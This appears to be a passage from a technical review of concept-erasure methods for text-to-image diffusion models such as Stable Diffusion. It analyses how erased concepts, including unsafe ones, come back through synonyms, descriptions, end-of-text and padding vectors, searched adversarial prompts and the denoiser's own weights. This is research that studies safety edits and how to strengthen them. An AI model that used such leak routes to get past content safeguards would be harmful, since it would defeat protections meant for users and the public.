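For object erasure, Lu and colleagues replace the preserved vectors with a penalty on any change to the matrix, because their usual source, captions from the MS-COCO image collection, mentions the objects they want to erase. With a negligible penalty weight, the target in the example keeps 96% of its signal, but the ordinary "table" moves to $(1, -0.19)$, slightly away from golf balls, even when the prompt never mentioned one. If a hundred neighbouring words at right angles to each other all carried the same trace, the target would keep only 20% of its signal, because deleting the shared coordinate would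 then change the matrix less than correcting each word separately.

The second stage trains an adapter for each target using LoRA, a technique that adds the product of two thin matrices to an existing weight matrix. Lu and colleagues generate eight images of the target and use a segmentation model to mark where the object is. They add noise to the images, run the denoiser on them, and train the adapter to reduce

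$$\sum_{i \in S} \sum_l \lVert A^i_{t,l} \odot M \rVert_F^2 ,$$

where $S$ contains the positions of the target's tokens, $A^i_{t,l}$ is the attention that image positions pay to token $i$ in layer $l$ at noise level $t$, and $M$ is the mask. In other words, the place where the airplane was should stop attending to "airplane". Training concentrates on noise levels from 200 to 400 out of 1,000, which occur after the rough outline of the picture has formed, so that concepts with a similar outline suffer less.

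The attention weights at each image position always add up to one, so any weight the adapter takes from "airplane" goes to other tokens. If those tokens contain traces of the airplane, the adapter gives those traces more weight.

When there are several targets, Lu and colleagues finish by solving another least-squares problem to find a single matrix that reproduces each adapter's output on its own target's text vectors.

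### Does editing the neighbours help?

Lu and colleagues tested the parts of MACE by erasing 100 celebrities at once and checking how often a face recogniser still identified them. They also measured how much the erasure damaged images of 100 other celebrities.

| Version | Erased faces recognised | Other faces recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 96.5% | 93.9% |
| Edit to neighbouring words only | 67.8% | 85.1% |
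| With adapters, added as a weighted sum | 0.1% | 32.2% |
| With adapters, merged by least squares | 18.7% | 61.8% |
| Same, with training focused on later denoising steps | 4.3% | 84.6% |

Editing the neighbours alone lowers recognition by almost 29 points. The drop may reflect a sizeable leak, but the edit may also have weakened the names themselves, as in the two-coordinate example. The celebrity experiments used preserved vectors, the version in which the target loses more. No row in the table keeps the adapters but omits the edit to the neighbours, so the table can't show what this edit adds to the finished method.

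The test prompts also make a leak hard to detect. Three of the five templates, such as "a portrait of" followed by the name, put the name last, so no ordinary word comes after it to pick up the concept. In the object experiments, every prompt had the form "a photo of the airplane". A leak into neighbouring words can't show up in those prompts, because only end-of-text and padding tokens follow the target.

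So something else must explain MACE's strong results on objects. Averaged over the ten CIFAR-10 classes, CLIP recognised the target in 98.6% of the original model's images, 13.5% of UCE's and 8.5% of MACE's. The adapters are the obvious candidate. Tuning may also have contributed, because Lu and colleagues chose the penalty weight for each class, from 0.1 for trucks to 1,000 for airplanes, but ran the competing methods in their recommended settings.

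### Why does "a small red wooden car" get through?

*Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha and colleagues, 2025) uses prompts that still name the target but describe it in more detail. Saha and colleagues combined each of 79 everyday objects with up to one of three sizes, one of three colours and one of three materials. This gives 64 prompts per object, from "car" to "a small red wooden car", and 5,056 in total. They applied six erasure methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4 and generated four images per prompt. They then used CLIP and three models that answer questions about images to check whether the object was there.

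CLIP detected the object in 92.7% of the unedited model's images, compared with 30.0% after UCE, 28.7% after MACE and 23.1% after RECE. The highest rate after any edit was 34.4%. The further the prompt's wording was from the object's plain name, the more often the object reappeared. In one example, every method suppressed "bird", but the edited models still drew a red bird.

The adjectives in these prompts come before the noun, so the causal mask prevents a word like "red" from absorbing anything from the noun it describes. The vector at "car", however, takes in "small", "red" and "wooden". These words also change the position of "car" in the prompt, and so the position vector that the encoder adds. The resulting vector differs somewhat from the one used in the edit. Since UCE shifts a vector in proportion to its overlap with the edited one, it may shift "car" less when the prompt has many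 adjectives, leaving the target's own word only partly covered by the edit.

RECE's lower rate comes with more damage to objects that the edit should have preserved. When Saha and colleagues prompted for such objects, CLIP found them in 92.2% of the unedited model's images, 66.9% of UCE's and 57.6% of RECE's. The losses were largest for concepts close to the target. With every method, for instance, erasing "blue couch" also left the model unable to draw a blue chair.

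Attention maps give a better hint of a real leak. In an unedited model, the attention to "couch" concentrates on the couch in the picture. Saha and colleagues found that this attention remained concentrated when an edit succeeded, but scattered over irrelevant parts of the image when the edit failed and the couch still appeared. Across the six methods, those with more surviving targets also had more scattered attention.

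If the couch appears in one part of the image while attention to the word "couch" is concentrated elsewhere, something other than that word's key is probably contributing to it. The source could be a later word whose vector carries information about the couch, the end-of-text position, or the denoiser completing a familiar shape. The finding is a correlation, so it can't be used to distinguish these causes. Replacing only the later words' vectors, with the rest of the prompt unchanged, would come closer to measuring how much those words contribute.

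Saha and colleagues also measured whether an adjective moves to another object when the edit erases its noun. Their prompts paired the target with a second object, as in "an image of a wooden bench and a bird", and they used CLIP to check whether the second object had taken on the adjective, in this case whether the bird had become wooden. This happened in 35.0% of images before the edit. Afterwards the rate ranged from 52.1% for UCE to 61.1% for the worst method.

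UCE doesn't change the text encoder, so the vector at "bird" is the same before and after the edit, and the increase must come from how the edited denoiser uses the vectors it receives. Saha and colleagues' attention maps fit this, since the attention to "wooden" moves from the bench to the bird. Part of the effect could still depend on a leak in the encoder, because "bird" comes after "wooden bench" and its vector can absorb information from both words. Evidently, information that an unedited model barely uses can become visible once an edit removes the object it described. The same could happen to traces of the target, though this experiment only measured adjectives.

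### Words that never mention the target

If a prompt uses a synonym instead of the target's name, the synonym's text vector contains nothing copied from that name. Whether the synonym still produces the concept in the image depends on how close its vector is to the edited one.

Lu and colleagues tested three synonyms for each CIFAR-10 class. Averaged over all classes, CLIP recognised the target in 83.6% of the images the original model generated from these synonyms, 23.2% of UCE's and 10.5% of MACE's. UCE's results varied widely between classes. After it erased "cat", the words "feline", "kitty" and "housecat" produced a recognisable cat in 2.6% of images, close to the 2.4% for "cat" itself. After it erased "automobile", that word still produced a recognisable automobile in 4.7% of images, but "car", "vehicle" and "motorcar" did so in 37.3%. For trucks, the figures were 20.6% for "truck"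 and 50.0% for "lorry", "rig" and "hauler". UCE therefore suppresses some synonyms without anyone listing them, presumably because their vectors overlap strongly with the target's, but it can't be relied on to suppress a particular word.

Broad categories are harder to erase. Saha and colleagues erased 11 of them, such as "vehicle" and "food", and then prompted for members of each. In seven of the 11, CLIP still assigned more than 80% of images to the erased category with each of the six methods tested. For vehicles, the rate was 95.7% before the edit and 94.2% after UCE. The lowest rate for any method and category was 57.4%, for MACE on indoor objects, compared with 86.0% for the unedited model.

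Saha and colleagues count this as evasion, but it is at least as much a matter of what the person making the edit asked to erase. The UCE formula receives a vector for "vehicle" but no information that cars are vehicles, and a developer who erases "food" may or may not want every pizza to disappear. These results do show that erasing a general term is a poor way to remove everything it covers.

Descriptions avoid the concept's name altogether. For each of the 206 concepts in their *EMMA* benchmark, Wei, Nakashima and Garcia (2025) had ChatGPT write up to ten synonyms or nicknames, five short descriptions and five long ones. One description for "dog" begins "a loyal and energetic companion with a wagging tail". They generated 30 images per prompt and used a classifier to look for the concept. They publish the percentage of images without it, so the table below subtracts their figures from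 100 to show the percentage with it. The table covers the benchmark's 79 objects, all tested on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

| Prompt | Unedited | ESD | UCE | MACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 94.3% | 10.3% | 17.4% | 1.4% |
| Synonym or nickname | 59.1% | 17.9% | 19.9% | 9.5% |
| Short description | 70.7% | 32.4% | 22.0% | 23.6% |
| Long description | 76.8% | 38.3% | 26.2% | 29.5% |

MACE is far better than UCE at blocking the name and slightly worse at blocking descriptions. This is expected from its design, because the adapters learn to turn attention away from the target's own tokens, and a description contains none of them. UCE's performance drops less between the name and the long descriptions, but mostly because it was worse at blocking the name to begin with.

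These rates should be compared with those of the unedited model. A long description evoked the object in 76.8% of images before any edit and in 26.2% after UCE, so about a third of the original effect survives. For names, the share is under a fifth. In the test of 40 art styles, long descriptions failed to evoke the style in 94.0% of images after UCE, but they had already failed in 89.1% on the unedited model. The style's appearance rate therefore fell only from 10.9% to 6.0%, which means more than half of the descriptions' original effect remained.

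Wei and colleagues conclude that current methods remove concepts only superficially. Their results support the narrower claim that an edit built around a name doesn't carry over well to descriptions of the same thing. The results aren't evidence of a leak in the encoder, because the descriptions contain no target word for it to copy from. Even if a developer fixed every leak between tokens, "a loyal and energetic companion" could still produce a dog.

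### Can an edit cover more wordings?

The obvious remedy is to erase more wordings. Saha and colleagues tried this by erasing an object together with all 63 of its described versions. When they erased the whole list at once, the models still drew couches and teddy bears. Erasing the versions one after another worked much better. No method then produced a teddy bear, although RECE and MACE still produced things that resembled couches. But this requires a long series of edits for each object, and each edit can also move vectors that belong to unrelated concepts. The list also contains only combinations of size, colour and material, so erasing it offers no particular protection against a synonym or a description.

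*Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Projection for Diffusion Models* proposes CASE, which builds the edit from activations in the cross-attention layers instead of from text vectors. "Dog" and a sentence about a loyal companion with a wagging tail may have quite different text vectors, but if both make the denoiser draw a dog, they should have some effects in common inside it. An edit aimed at those shared effects could cover wordings that nobody thought to list. How many it covers would still depend on which prompts supplied the activations, and the more broadly the edit reaches, the harder it becomes to preserve the model's ability to draw wolves and foxes.

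## What do the end-of-text and padding positions carry?

For the prompt "a photo of a golf ball", the end-of-text token (EOT) and padding fill 70 of Stable Diffusion 1.4's 77 text positions, and all 70 can carry information from the full phrase. An edit built from the words' vectors changes these positions only to the extent that their own vectors overlap with the words' vectors. They could therefore still lead the model to generate a golf ball, even if the edit covered every word in the prompt.

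### Why the last vector summarises the prompt

The EOT position can draw on the whole prompt, and its vector retains much of it because of how OpenAI trained CLIP. The text encoder turns a caption into one vector, taken from the EOT position, and an image encoder turns a picture into another. Training pulls the two vectors together when the caption and picture match and pushes them apart when they don't. To match a photo of a golf ball on wet grass, the EOT vector has to encode the ball, the grass and the wetness. Kim and No (2026), in *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings*, point out that it is the only text vector this training optimises directly. The vectors at the word positions affect the training only through what the EOT position takes from them.

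Stable Diffusion uses the encoder differently, since its denoiser reads all 77 vectors. In *Towards Understanding the Working Mechanism of Text-to-Image Diffusion Model*, Yi, Li and colleagues (2024) averaged the cross-attention weights in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and found that the start marker receives more than 90% of the weight. They conclude that it mainly adjusts how much weight is left for the other positions. The start marker carries no information about the prompt and has the same value in the empty prompt, so its contribution should largely cancel in the difference that classifier-free guidance amplifies. The picture depends on how the remaining few percent is divided among the words, the EOT and the padding.

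### What fills the empty positions?

Stable Diffusion 1.4 fills the empty positions by repeating the end-of-text (EOT) token. Each copy is the same token and follows the same prompt, so the copies' vectors are nearly identical. The small differences come from each copy's position and from the earlier copies it can attend to. In *Get What You Want, Not What You Don't*, Li, van de Weijer and colleagues (2024) measured this redundancy on 100 images. They rebuilt all of the EOT vectors from an average of about eight independent directions, and the images hardly changed.

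*STEDiff* (2026) finds that the later copies of the EOT vector drift away from the first, much more sharply when the prompt is complex. The first vector therefore approximates the rest well in "a photo of a golf ball" but less well in a long description with several objects.

Repetition also makes the summary louder. Suppose that $m$ positions have the same key, each with score $s$, and that the exponentiated scores of all other positions add up to $R$. Together the $m$ positions receive the share

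$$\frac{m\,e^{s}}{m\,e^{s}+R} = \frac{e^{\,s+\ln m}}{e^{\,s+\ln m}+R},$$

which is what a single position would receive if its score were higher by $\ln m$. For 70 copies, that is an increase of 4.2. A vector that would get 0.1% of the attention by itself gets about 6.5% as 70 copies, and since the copies have nearly the same value too, the effect on the picture is almost that of one much stronger EOT.

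Stable Diffusion 2 doesn't have this repetition. It replaced OpenAI's encoder with OpenCLIP, an open reimplementation, whose tokenizer fills the empty positions with the token for an exclamation mark. Kim and No plotted the vectors for one prompt in both encoders. The EOT and padding vectors form one cluster in version 1.4 and two in version 2.1. The exclamation marks come after the EOT, so they can also attend to the whole prompt. But the causal mask keeps them from influencing the EOT vector, so CLIP's training objective doesn't push the encoder to store anything useful in them.

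SDXL joins the vectors from both encoders at each position, so its padding probably consists of repeated EOT tokens in one encoder and exclamation marks in the other.

### What the picture loses without them

Early evidence came from prompts that ask for something to be left out. Given "a man without glasses", Stable Diffusion usually draws a man with glasses. Li and colleagues tried to prevent this by setting text vectors to zero before the denoiser reads them. Zeroing the vector at "glasses" did not remove the glasses, and neither did zeroing all the EOT vectors. Zeroing both did remove the glasses, but often caused other unwanted changes to the image.

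Either source was therefore enough to produce the glasses, so a cross-attention edit that completely blocks the word may still leave a sufficient signal at the end of the prompt. That signal also seems to be concentrated in a few directions. When Li and colleagues stacked the vector at "glasses" and the EOT vectors into one matrix, removing its two strongest directions made the glasses disappear, but removing the 70 weakest did not.

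In *TRCE*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025) set the cross-attention maps of more and more EOT positions to zero, so that these positions added nothing to the image. Their prompts asked for a photo of a person and implied an unsafe concept by stating that something was absent. With all the EOT positions at zero, the model still drew the person, but it included the thing the prompt said was absent, and the implied concept was gone. The implied concept came back when one or two of the roughly 70 positions were left unchanged.

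If zeroing a map leaves the other positions' weights unchanged, the surviving position kept only its original small share of the attention, and that share was enough to carry the implied concept. The experiment uses one prompt template, and its results are example images without counts, apparently from the unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4. It shows that a single EOT position can carry an implied concept, but not how often this happens.

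Yi and colleagues took 1,000 pairs of prompts in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and replaced the first prompt's EOT with the second's, keeping the first prompt's words. The images tended to match the second prompt, especially in shape. With "a blue bird" and "a brown chair", the object matched the prompt that supplied the EOT, though some of the information in the original words still came through. The EOT had most of its influence in the early denoising steps, when the overall shape forms. This fits an earlier demonstration in MACE, where the model still drew a puppy after the final EOT vector replaced the vector at "puppy".

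Kim and No did the same kind of swap in version 1.4. Swapping only the first EOT had no visible effect, and the image followed the other prompt only when the padding was swapped too. Yi and colleagues presumably also swapped the repeated copies of the EOT, since their swap would otherwise have had little effect.

### Do the words matter at all?

Kim and No studied memorised prompts, which make the model reproduce a particular training image almost exactly, whatever the random seed. They assembled 458 of these prompts, removed parts of the text input, and measured how similar the result was to the original output. They used a measure from copy detection, in which values above 0.5 count as a copy.

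| Text vectors the denoiser received, besides the start marker | Similarity to the original output |
|---|---|
| Everything except the first EOT | 0.95 |
| Padding only, with its average in the other positions | 0.50 |
| First EOT and padding, words zeroed | 0.42 |
| Words and first EOT, padding zeroed | 0.07 |
| Words only | 0.04 |

By this measure, the padding matters most, and losing the first EOT hardly matters because dozens of near-copies remain. But the measure tests whether the model drew the same picture, so a golf ball photographed from another angle would fail. The CLIP score instead rates how well an image fits its prompt. Zeroing all of the padding lowered it only from 0.32 to 0.29, and zeroing the words instead gave the same score. Without the padding, the model no longer copied the training image but still drew something that fit the prompt reasonably well.

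Results on ordinary prompts are similar. Kim and No replaced the repeated EOT tokens with exclamation marks in 1,500 such prompts, and the CLIP score for Stable Diffusion 1.4 stayed at 0.35. When they also zeroed the one remaining EOT vector, the score fell to 0.34. Some information may have moved into the exclamation marks, since they also come after the words, but the model evidently doesn't need dozens of summaries of an ordinary prompt to draw what it describes.

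Two papers on another family of erasure methods go further and treat the words as more important than the EOT. In *Precise, Fast, and Low-cost Concept Erasure in Value Space*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) zeroed the values at either the EOT positions or all the others, and concluded from the images that the content positions carry more of the prompt's distinctive features. But for simplicity they counted the start marker as content. If that marker receives over 90% of the attention, zeroing it along with the words removes far more than the words' contribution, so the comparison is uneven.

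*Uni-AdaVD* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between concepts that a prompt names and concepts that it implies. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, zeroing the values at the content words removed the cartoon dog Snoopy, a named concept, while zeroing the EOT values worked better for an unsafe concept that tends to emerge from the prompt as a whole. This too rests on a handful of images, and it does not fit well with the glasses result, where the prompt named the glasses and they still appeared without their own vector. Still, the distinction fits much of the evidence. For "Snoopy", one token position carries almost all of the concept. An implied concept arises from several words together, and CLIP trained the EOT position to combine them. A golf ball is somewhere in between because its name has two parts.

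### Padding in six other models

None of this necessarily applies to other generators, which have different text encoders and filler tokens. *Padding Tone* (Toker, Galil and colleagues, 2025) compared six generators. Four of them (Stable Diffusion 2, SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX) use text encoders that stayed frozen while the image model was trained. In the other two, the text encoder was also trained on the image task: LDM, an early latent diffusion model with its own BERT text encoder, and LLaMA-UNet, which combines the language model LLaMA with a U-Net.

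Toker and colleagues sampled prompts from an existing benchmark and had GPT-4o write 500 new ones in a similar style, to avoid prompts the models might have seen in training. They generated ten images per prompt, each from a different seed, or 5,000 images for each model and condition.

Their first intervention acts between the text encoder and the denoiser. They encode the prompt as usual and separately encode a sequence of only padding. The vectors from the second sequence, which they call clean pads, contain no information about the prompt. They then replace either the padding vectors or the prompt vectors with clean pads and generate an image from the mixture. This is gentler than zeroing because the denoiser receives vectors of the kind the encoder produces.

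Toker and colleagues use the CLIP score and the Kernel Inception Distance (KID) to compare the results with images from the full prompt. KID measures how far apart two sets of images are, so a low KID means that the results look like the images from the full prompt.

| Model | Text encoder | KID, prompt vectors kept | KID, padding vectors kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2 | frozen | 0.02 | 31.09 |
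| Stable Diffusion 3 | frozen | 0.01 | 15.74 |
| FLUX | frozen | 0.01 | 14.52 |
| LDM | trained | 0.88 | 4.53 |
| LLaMA-UNet | adapted | 7.37 | 0.48 |

With a frozen encoder, clean padding makes almost no difference, and the original padding alone produces images unrelated to the prompt. Toker and colleagues also place SDXL in this group but report no KID for it. Their evidence for SDXL is CLIP scores, attention maps in which only the words and the EOT respond strongly to the main objects, and sample images that look just as good without padding.

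In LLaMA-UNet, images made from the padding vectors are closer to the full result than images made from the prompt vectors. The padding nearest the prompt carries the most information. The first fifth of the padding gives a CLIP score of 0.30, the second fifth 0.23 and the third 0.17. When Toker and colleagues gradually reduced the strength of the adapter that fits LLaMA to the image task, fewer padding positions carried information. The encoder seems to have learned to use the padding during training.

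Padding positions that start out clean can pick up information during denoising if the model updates its text vectors. Stable Diffusion 2 and SDXL keep these vectors fixed, but FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3 use joint attention, which updates text and image together. The second intervention tests whether padding picks up information this way. Toker and colleagues run the full prompt and the padding-only prompt side by side, and before every attention block at every denoising step, they replace either the prompt positions or the padding positions with their clean counterparts.

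They report the figures for FLUX:

| What FLUX could use throughout denoising | Similarity to the full image | Match with the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Full prompt and its padding | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| Prompt positions only | 0.91 | 0.33 |
| Padding positions only | 0.72 | 0.22 |
| First fifth of the padding only | 0.58 | 0.21 |
| Second fifth of the padding only | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| Clean padding only | 0.46 | 0.10 |

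FLUX reaches a similarity of 0.46 with no prompt at all, so the 0.72 from the padding alone covers somewhat more than half of the distance to the 0.91 of the prompt positions. The padding seems to hold more visual than verbal information. For "a cozy living room with a raccoon napping on the couch", it gave a cosy-looking picture that didn't otherwise match the prompt well, and for two dogs writing poetry it kept several visual features but not the writing. Toker and colleagues compare these positions to registers, places where the model can store intermediate results.

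Zhou and colleagues' masking test on FLUX is compatible with this. Zeroing the values at the content words did not reliably remove the target, and neither did zeroing the values at the end. They attribute this result to the T5 encoder, which has no causal mask and spreads information over all the words. Another possible reason is that the padding positions accumulate information during denoising, and their test can't distinguish between the two explanations.

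### Is padding empty or decisive?

Kim and No say their results contradict *Padding Tone* (Toker and colleagues), which concluded that models with frozen text encoders ignore padding. Stable Diffusion 1.4 has a frozen text encoder, yet its padding strongly affects memorised images. But Toker and colleagues didn't test any 1.x version. They tested Stable Diffusion 2, which pads prompts with exclamation marks, and their appendix treats the end-of-text token separately.

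That appendix resolves most of the conflict. When every position except the EOT was replaced with clean padding, Stable Diffusion 2 still reached a CLIP score of 0.31, compared with 0.33 for the full prompt. SDXL reached 0.30, compared with 0.34. A single EOT vector is nearly enough for the model to draw what the prompt describes. The main experiment must therefore have counted the EOT as part of the prompt, since the images from the padding would otherwise have been much better.

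Both groups therefore found a highly informative EOT vector. They disagree about "padding" because the word refers to different tokens. In Stable Diffusion 1.4 it means dozens of further EOT vectors, and in Stable Diffusion 2 it means a neutral filler. Kim and No's own experiment supports this reading: when they put exclamation marks into the padding of version 1.4, the average similarity to the original output for memorised prompts dropped to 0.14. (Version 1.4 never encountered such padding in training, so part of the drop could come from the unfamiliar input.)

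SDXL fits this explanation less well. If one of its two text encoders pads the prompt by repeating the EOT token, the padding should carry at least some of the prompt, yet images generated from the padding alone matched the prompt poorly. This may be because the denoiser learned to rely on the other encoder, which supplies the larger part of each vector.

The padding token determines how many positions a cross-attention edit has to handle. Stable Diffusion 2 has one vector that summarises the prompt, while version 1.4 has 70 such vectors for a short prompt. Those 70 are so similar that an edit that handles one will handle most of the others.

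### Editing the end-of-text vector

The experiments so far all used unedited models, so they show that the EOT positions can carry a concept, but not that the concept gets past an edit through them. The main evidence from edited models comes from the erasure method that Chen and colleagues propose in *TRCE*.

Its first stage is a closed-form edit to the key and value matrices, with the same kind of objective as UCE but different vectors. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o list 20 synonyms for the target and put each into 15 sentence templates to make 300 prompts. They paired each prompt with a copy that replaces the target with an opposite, harmless concept. The edited matrices map the first EOT vector of each target prompt to the output that the original matrices gave for the first EOT vector of its copy. Because the prompts in a pair are otherwise identical, the edit should remove the target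 from the EOT summary but keep the setting.

Chen and colleagues use only the first EOT because the other copies are so similar to it that including them would mostly add computation. The new matrix affects these near-copies almost the same way it affects the first EOT. The drift reported in *STEDiff* suggests that this works less well toward the end of a complex prompt, where the vectors overlap less with the first EOT.

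They tested the choice of vectors by erasing an unsafe concept from Stable Diffusion 1.4. They then used a detector to check for the concept in images generated from 931 user-written prompts and from four sets of prompts produced by automatic searches.

| Vectors used for the edit | Found with user prompts | Found with searched prompts (average of four sets) |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 34.7% | 70.1% |
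| Target word | 22.8% | 53.1% |
| First EOT | 5.1% | 9.8% |
| First EOT and target word | 6.3% | 10.3% |
| First EOT and start marker | 6.6% | 11.2% |

The difference between the second and third rows is large, with little loss of image quality. Adding the start marker made the results slightly worse. This is expected from the objective, because the extra term only discourages changes to the matrix, as do the words before the target in MACE.

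The table doesn't prove that the concept reached the image through the EOT positions, because the edit also changes the matrix's output for the words. An EOT vector overlaps with the vectors of the words it summarises, so part of the improvement could come from the change to the words. Separating the two effects would require zeroing the EOT attention maps in a model whose target word had already been edited, and checking whether the concept then disappeared.

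The target-word row is also a weak baseline. UCE, run from its official code in the same paper, left the concept in 8.2% of images from user prompts and 27.1% of images from searched prompts, far less than Chen and colleagues' own edit to the target word. The EOT edit still beats UCE, but by a smaller margin than it beats the target-word edit in the table.

Its success depends on the number of examples. When the edit used one synonym instead of 20, the detector found the concept in 19.9% of the images from user prompts and 57.4% of those from searched prompts, about as many as after the edit to the target word. With a single sentence template, the figures were 25.0% and 50.9%. The EOT is useful because it summarises the whole prompt, but this also means that its vector changes with every sentence, so an edit computed from a few sentences overlaps only partly with the vectors from others.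 The 300 prompts supply enough variety for most test prompts, but not all.

A second stage removes much of what remains by fine-tuning the denoiser's self-attention layers and the query matrices of its cross-attention layers. It steers the early noise estimates toward those the original model makes for the harmless concept and away from those it makes for the target. Together, the two stages leave the concept in 1.3% of the images for both kinds of prompt. The second stage alone leaves it in 13.9% and 36.2%, so it can't replace the text-side edit.

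The full TRCE method also did well at erasing Van Gogh's style. Chen and colleagues used 20 prompts and asked GPT-4o whether each image was in the artist's style. It recognised the style in 95% of the original model's images, 90% of UCE's, 35% of RECE's and 20% of TRCE's. Accuracy on other artists' styles was 95% before any edit, 88% after UCE and 85% after TRCE. In the ErasePro comparison, however, CLIP recognised none of four erased styles after UCE, so the results evidently depend a great deal on the judge and the prompts. TRCE's figure also seems to include its second stage, so the 70-point gap between UCE and TRCE doesn't isolate the effect of the EOT edit.

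*TEA* (2026), which changes the text encoder itself, offers some independent support. It trains the encoder so that the vectors of a target prompt resemble those of a prompt with an anchor concept in the target's place. Aligning only the positions of the target's own words did less harm to ordinary images, but prompts found by automatic search then brought the concept back more often. The method therefore aligns every position except the padding, including the EOT, which summarises the sentence. This comparison groups the EOT with the neighbouring words, so it doesn't show how much of the leak went through each.

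## Can the denoiser draw the concept with little help from the text?

Suppose an edit dealt with all 77 text vectors perfectly, so that "a photo of a golf ball" gave the denoiser no more information than an empty prompt. The convolutions and self-attention layers that used to draw the golf ball would still have their old weights. They work on the latent, which can resemble a golf ball even when the prompt doesn't mention one.

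### What the denoiser learns without captions

To make classifier-free guidance possible, Stable Diffusion's developers left out some of the captions during training. In those cases the denoiser had to estimate the noise in a noisy picture of a golf ball from the picture alone. For a noisy latent $z_t$, the best possible estimate is

$$\epsilon_{\text{empty}}(z_t) = \frac{z_t - \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\;\mathbb{E}[z_0 \mid z_t]}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}} ,$$

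where $z_0$ is the clean latent and $\bar\alpha_t$ is a number that rises from almost zero at the start of sampling to almost one at the end. The expectation is an average over all the clean pictures that could lie behind $z_t$, weighted by how probable each one is. If $z_t$ is close to pure noise, the average covers nearly everything in the training data and comes out as a blur. If $z_t$ shows a round white shape with a hint of dimples, golf balls dominate the average. A denoiser that gets this estimate right has to know what golf balls look like, with or without a caption.

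The prompt adds a second term. By Bayes' rule,

$$\nabla \log p(z_t \mid c) = \nabla \log p(z_t) + \nabla \log p(c \mid z_t),$$

where $c$ is the prompt and the gradients are taken with respect to $z_t$. Up to a negative factor, the first term on the right is the empty-prompt estimate, and the second is the difference that guidance multiplies. A cross-attention edit mostly changes the second term and barely affects the first.

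Suppose one training picture in 10,000 contains a golf ball. From random noise and an empty prompt, the model will then draw a golf ball about once in 10,000 images, so an edited model that treats "golf ball" like an empty prompt will seem to have lost the concept. But if the latent already fits a golf ball 100,000 times better than it fits the alternatives, the odds are ten to one in favour of a golf ball, even with an empty prompt. Normally the prompt raises the odds at the start of denoising. A latent can also raise them, which is why Weng and colleagues could recover targets from inverted latents with an empty prompt, and *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (2025) reports that the starting latents that do this are no less likely than ordinary ones.

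### Tracing a style to a layer

In 2023 it was still an open question which layers of Stable Diffusion hold this visual knowledge. Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, approached it with causal tracing, a method from research on language models that compares three runs of the same model:

- The clean run draws, for example, a bicycle in the style of Van Gogh.
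- The corrupted run adds random noise to the word embedding of "Van Gogh", and the picture loses the style.
- The restored run repeats the corrupted one but copies in the output of a single layer from the clean run, at every denoising step.

If the style comes back in the restored run, that layer counts as causal for style. Basu and colleagues judged whether it had come back by the CLIP score between the picture and the original caption, with a threshold based on human ratings. They divided the denoiser into 70 layers and tested each with 168 captions about objects in various places, 560 about artistic styles, 560 about colours and a set about actions.

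The causal layers were spread throughout the denoiser, most densely in the part that enlarges the grid again. The first self-attention layer was causal for style but not for objects, colours or actions. The cross-attention layer in the middle of the network was causal only for actions. Basu and colleagues conclude that the cross-attention layers are not causally important and that much of the knowledge sits in the self-attention layers and convolutional blocks, although their result for actions is an exception. In another test, they added noise to the entire text embedding, and restoring a single layer could still bring the picture close to the original.

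The method is biased against cross-attention, so this result doesn't show that UCE edits the wrong layers. The text enters through 16 cross-attention layers, and restoring one leaves the other 15 with corrupted vectors. Each layer could look unimportant alone even if all 16 together determined what the picture shows.

The first self-attention layer in Stable Diffusion's U-Net comes before every cross-attention layer, so within each denoising step it runs before any text enters. Its output can differ between the clean and corrupted runs only because the two latents have drifted apart in earlier steps. Restoring that output therefore brings Van Gogh back by copying in features from a half-finished Van Gogh picture at each step. This is weak evidence of where the model stores Van Gogh's style, but it shows that the rest of the denoiser can turn such features into a finished painting while the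 text is noise. For erasure, that may be the more important finding.

In the text encoder, by contrast, only one state was causal, the first self-attention layer at the last token of the subject. Basu and colleagues therefore built their erasure method, DIFF-QUICKFIX, to edit that layer's output matrix. The edit uses a least-squares formula much like UCE's and takes less than a second. Editing any of the other 11 self-attention layers had no useful effect. They chose the encoder because the knowledge in the denoiser seemed too scattered for a targeted edit, so their method leaves the denoiser's weights unchanged.

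### Later work on cross-attention

Later studies have attributed a larger role to cross-attention than the 2023 paper did. *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2024) tests layers differently, by giving a few cross-attention layers a different text and checking whether the picture changes to match. In SDXL, a small subset of the 70 cross-attention layers was enough to control various attributes. Five people compared 132 pairs of images, each with one image from the normal model and one made with altered inputs to the identified layers, and confirmed the effect in about 93% of cases. In DeepFloyd, an image generator that uses the T5 encoder, however, the important layers depended on the prompt.

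Control over lettering inside a picture, such as the words on a sign, is even more concentrated. *Precise Parameter Localization for Textual Generation in Diffusion Models* (2025) replaced the computations of individual attention layers with those for another prompt and read the resulting signs with text-recognition software. Three layers in SDXL, one in DeepFloyd IF and one in Stable Diffusion 3 determined which words appeared.

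These results can be reconciled with the 2023 ones. A single layer can determine *which* letters appear on a sign even though drawing them presumably takes much of the network. Similarly, a few cross-attention layers can determine whether a picture gets Van Gogh's style while other layers produce the brushstrokes. Editing those few layers may work very well as long as the signal to use the style comes from them.

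*Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers* (2025) finds that the number of blocks involved varies with the architecture and the type of knowledge. In FLUX, two blocks were enough to lower the CLIP score for copyrighted subjects, while other models needed more. Its erasure experiment fine-tuned five of the 28 blocks of PixArt-α, a transformer-based generator, on the styles of 30 artists. But each PixArt-α block includes self-attention, cross-attention and a feed-forward layer, so finding the right block doesn't show which kind of layer inside it matters.

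### Seven ways to erase the same 13 concepts

All of that work traces knowledge in unedited models. The most direct comparison of *edited* models comes from Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (a different group from the one behind MACE). They erased ten objects, among them golf balls, churches, French horns and English springer spaniels, and three art styles (Van Gogh, Picasso and Andy Warhol) from Stable Diffusion 1.4. They did this with seven methods, which differ both in the weights they change and in what they aim for:

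- **UCE** and **RECE** are closed-form edits to the cross-attention.
- **ESD-x** is the version of Erased Stable Diffusion that trains the cross-attention layers, and **ESD-u** is the version that trains the rest of the denoiser.
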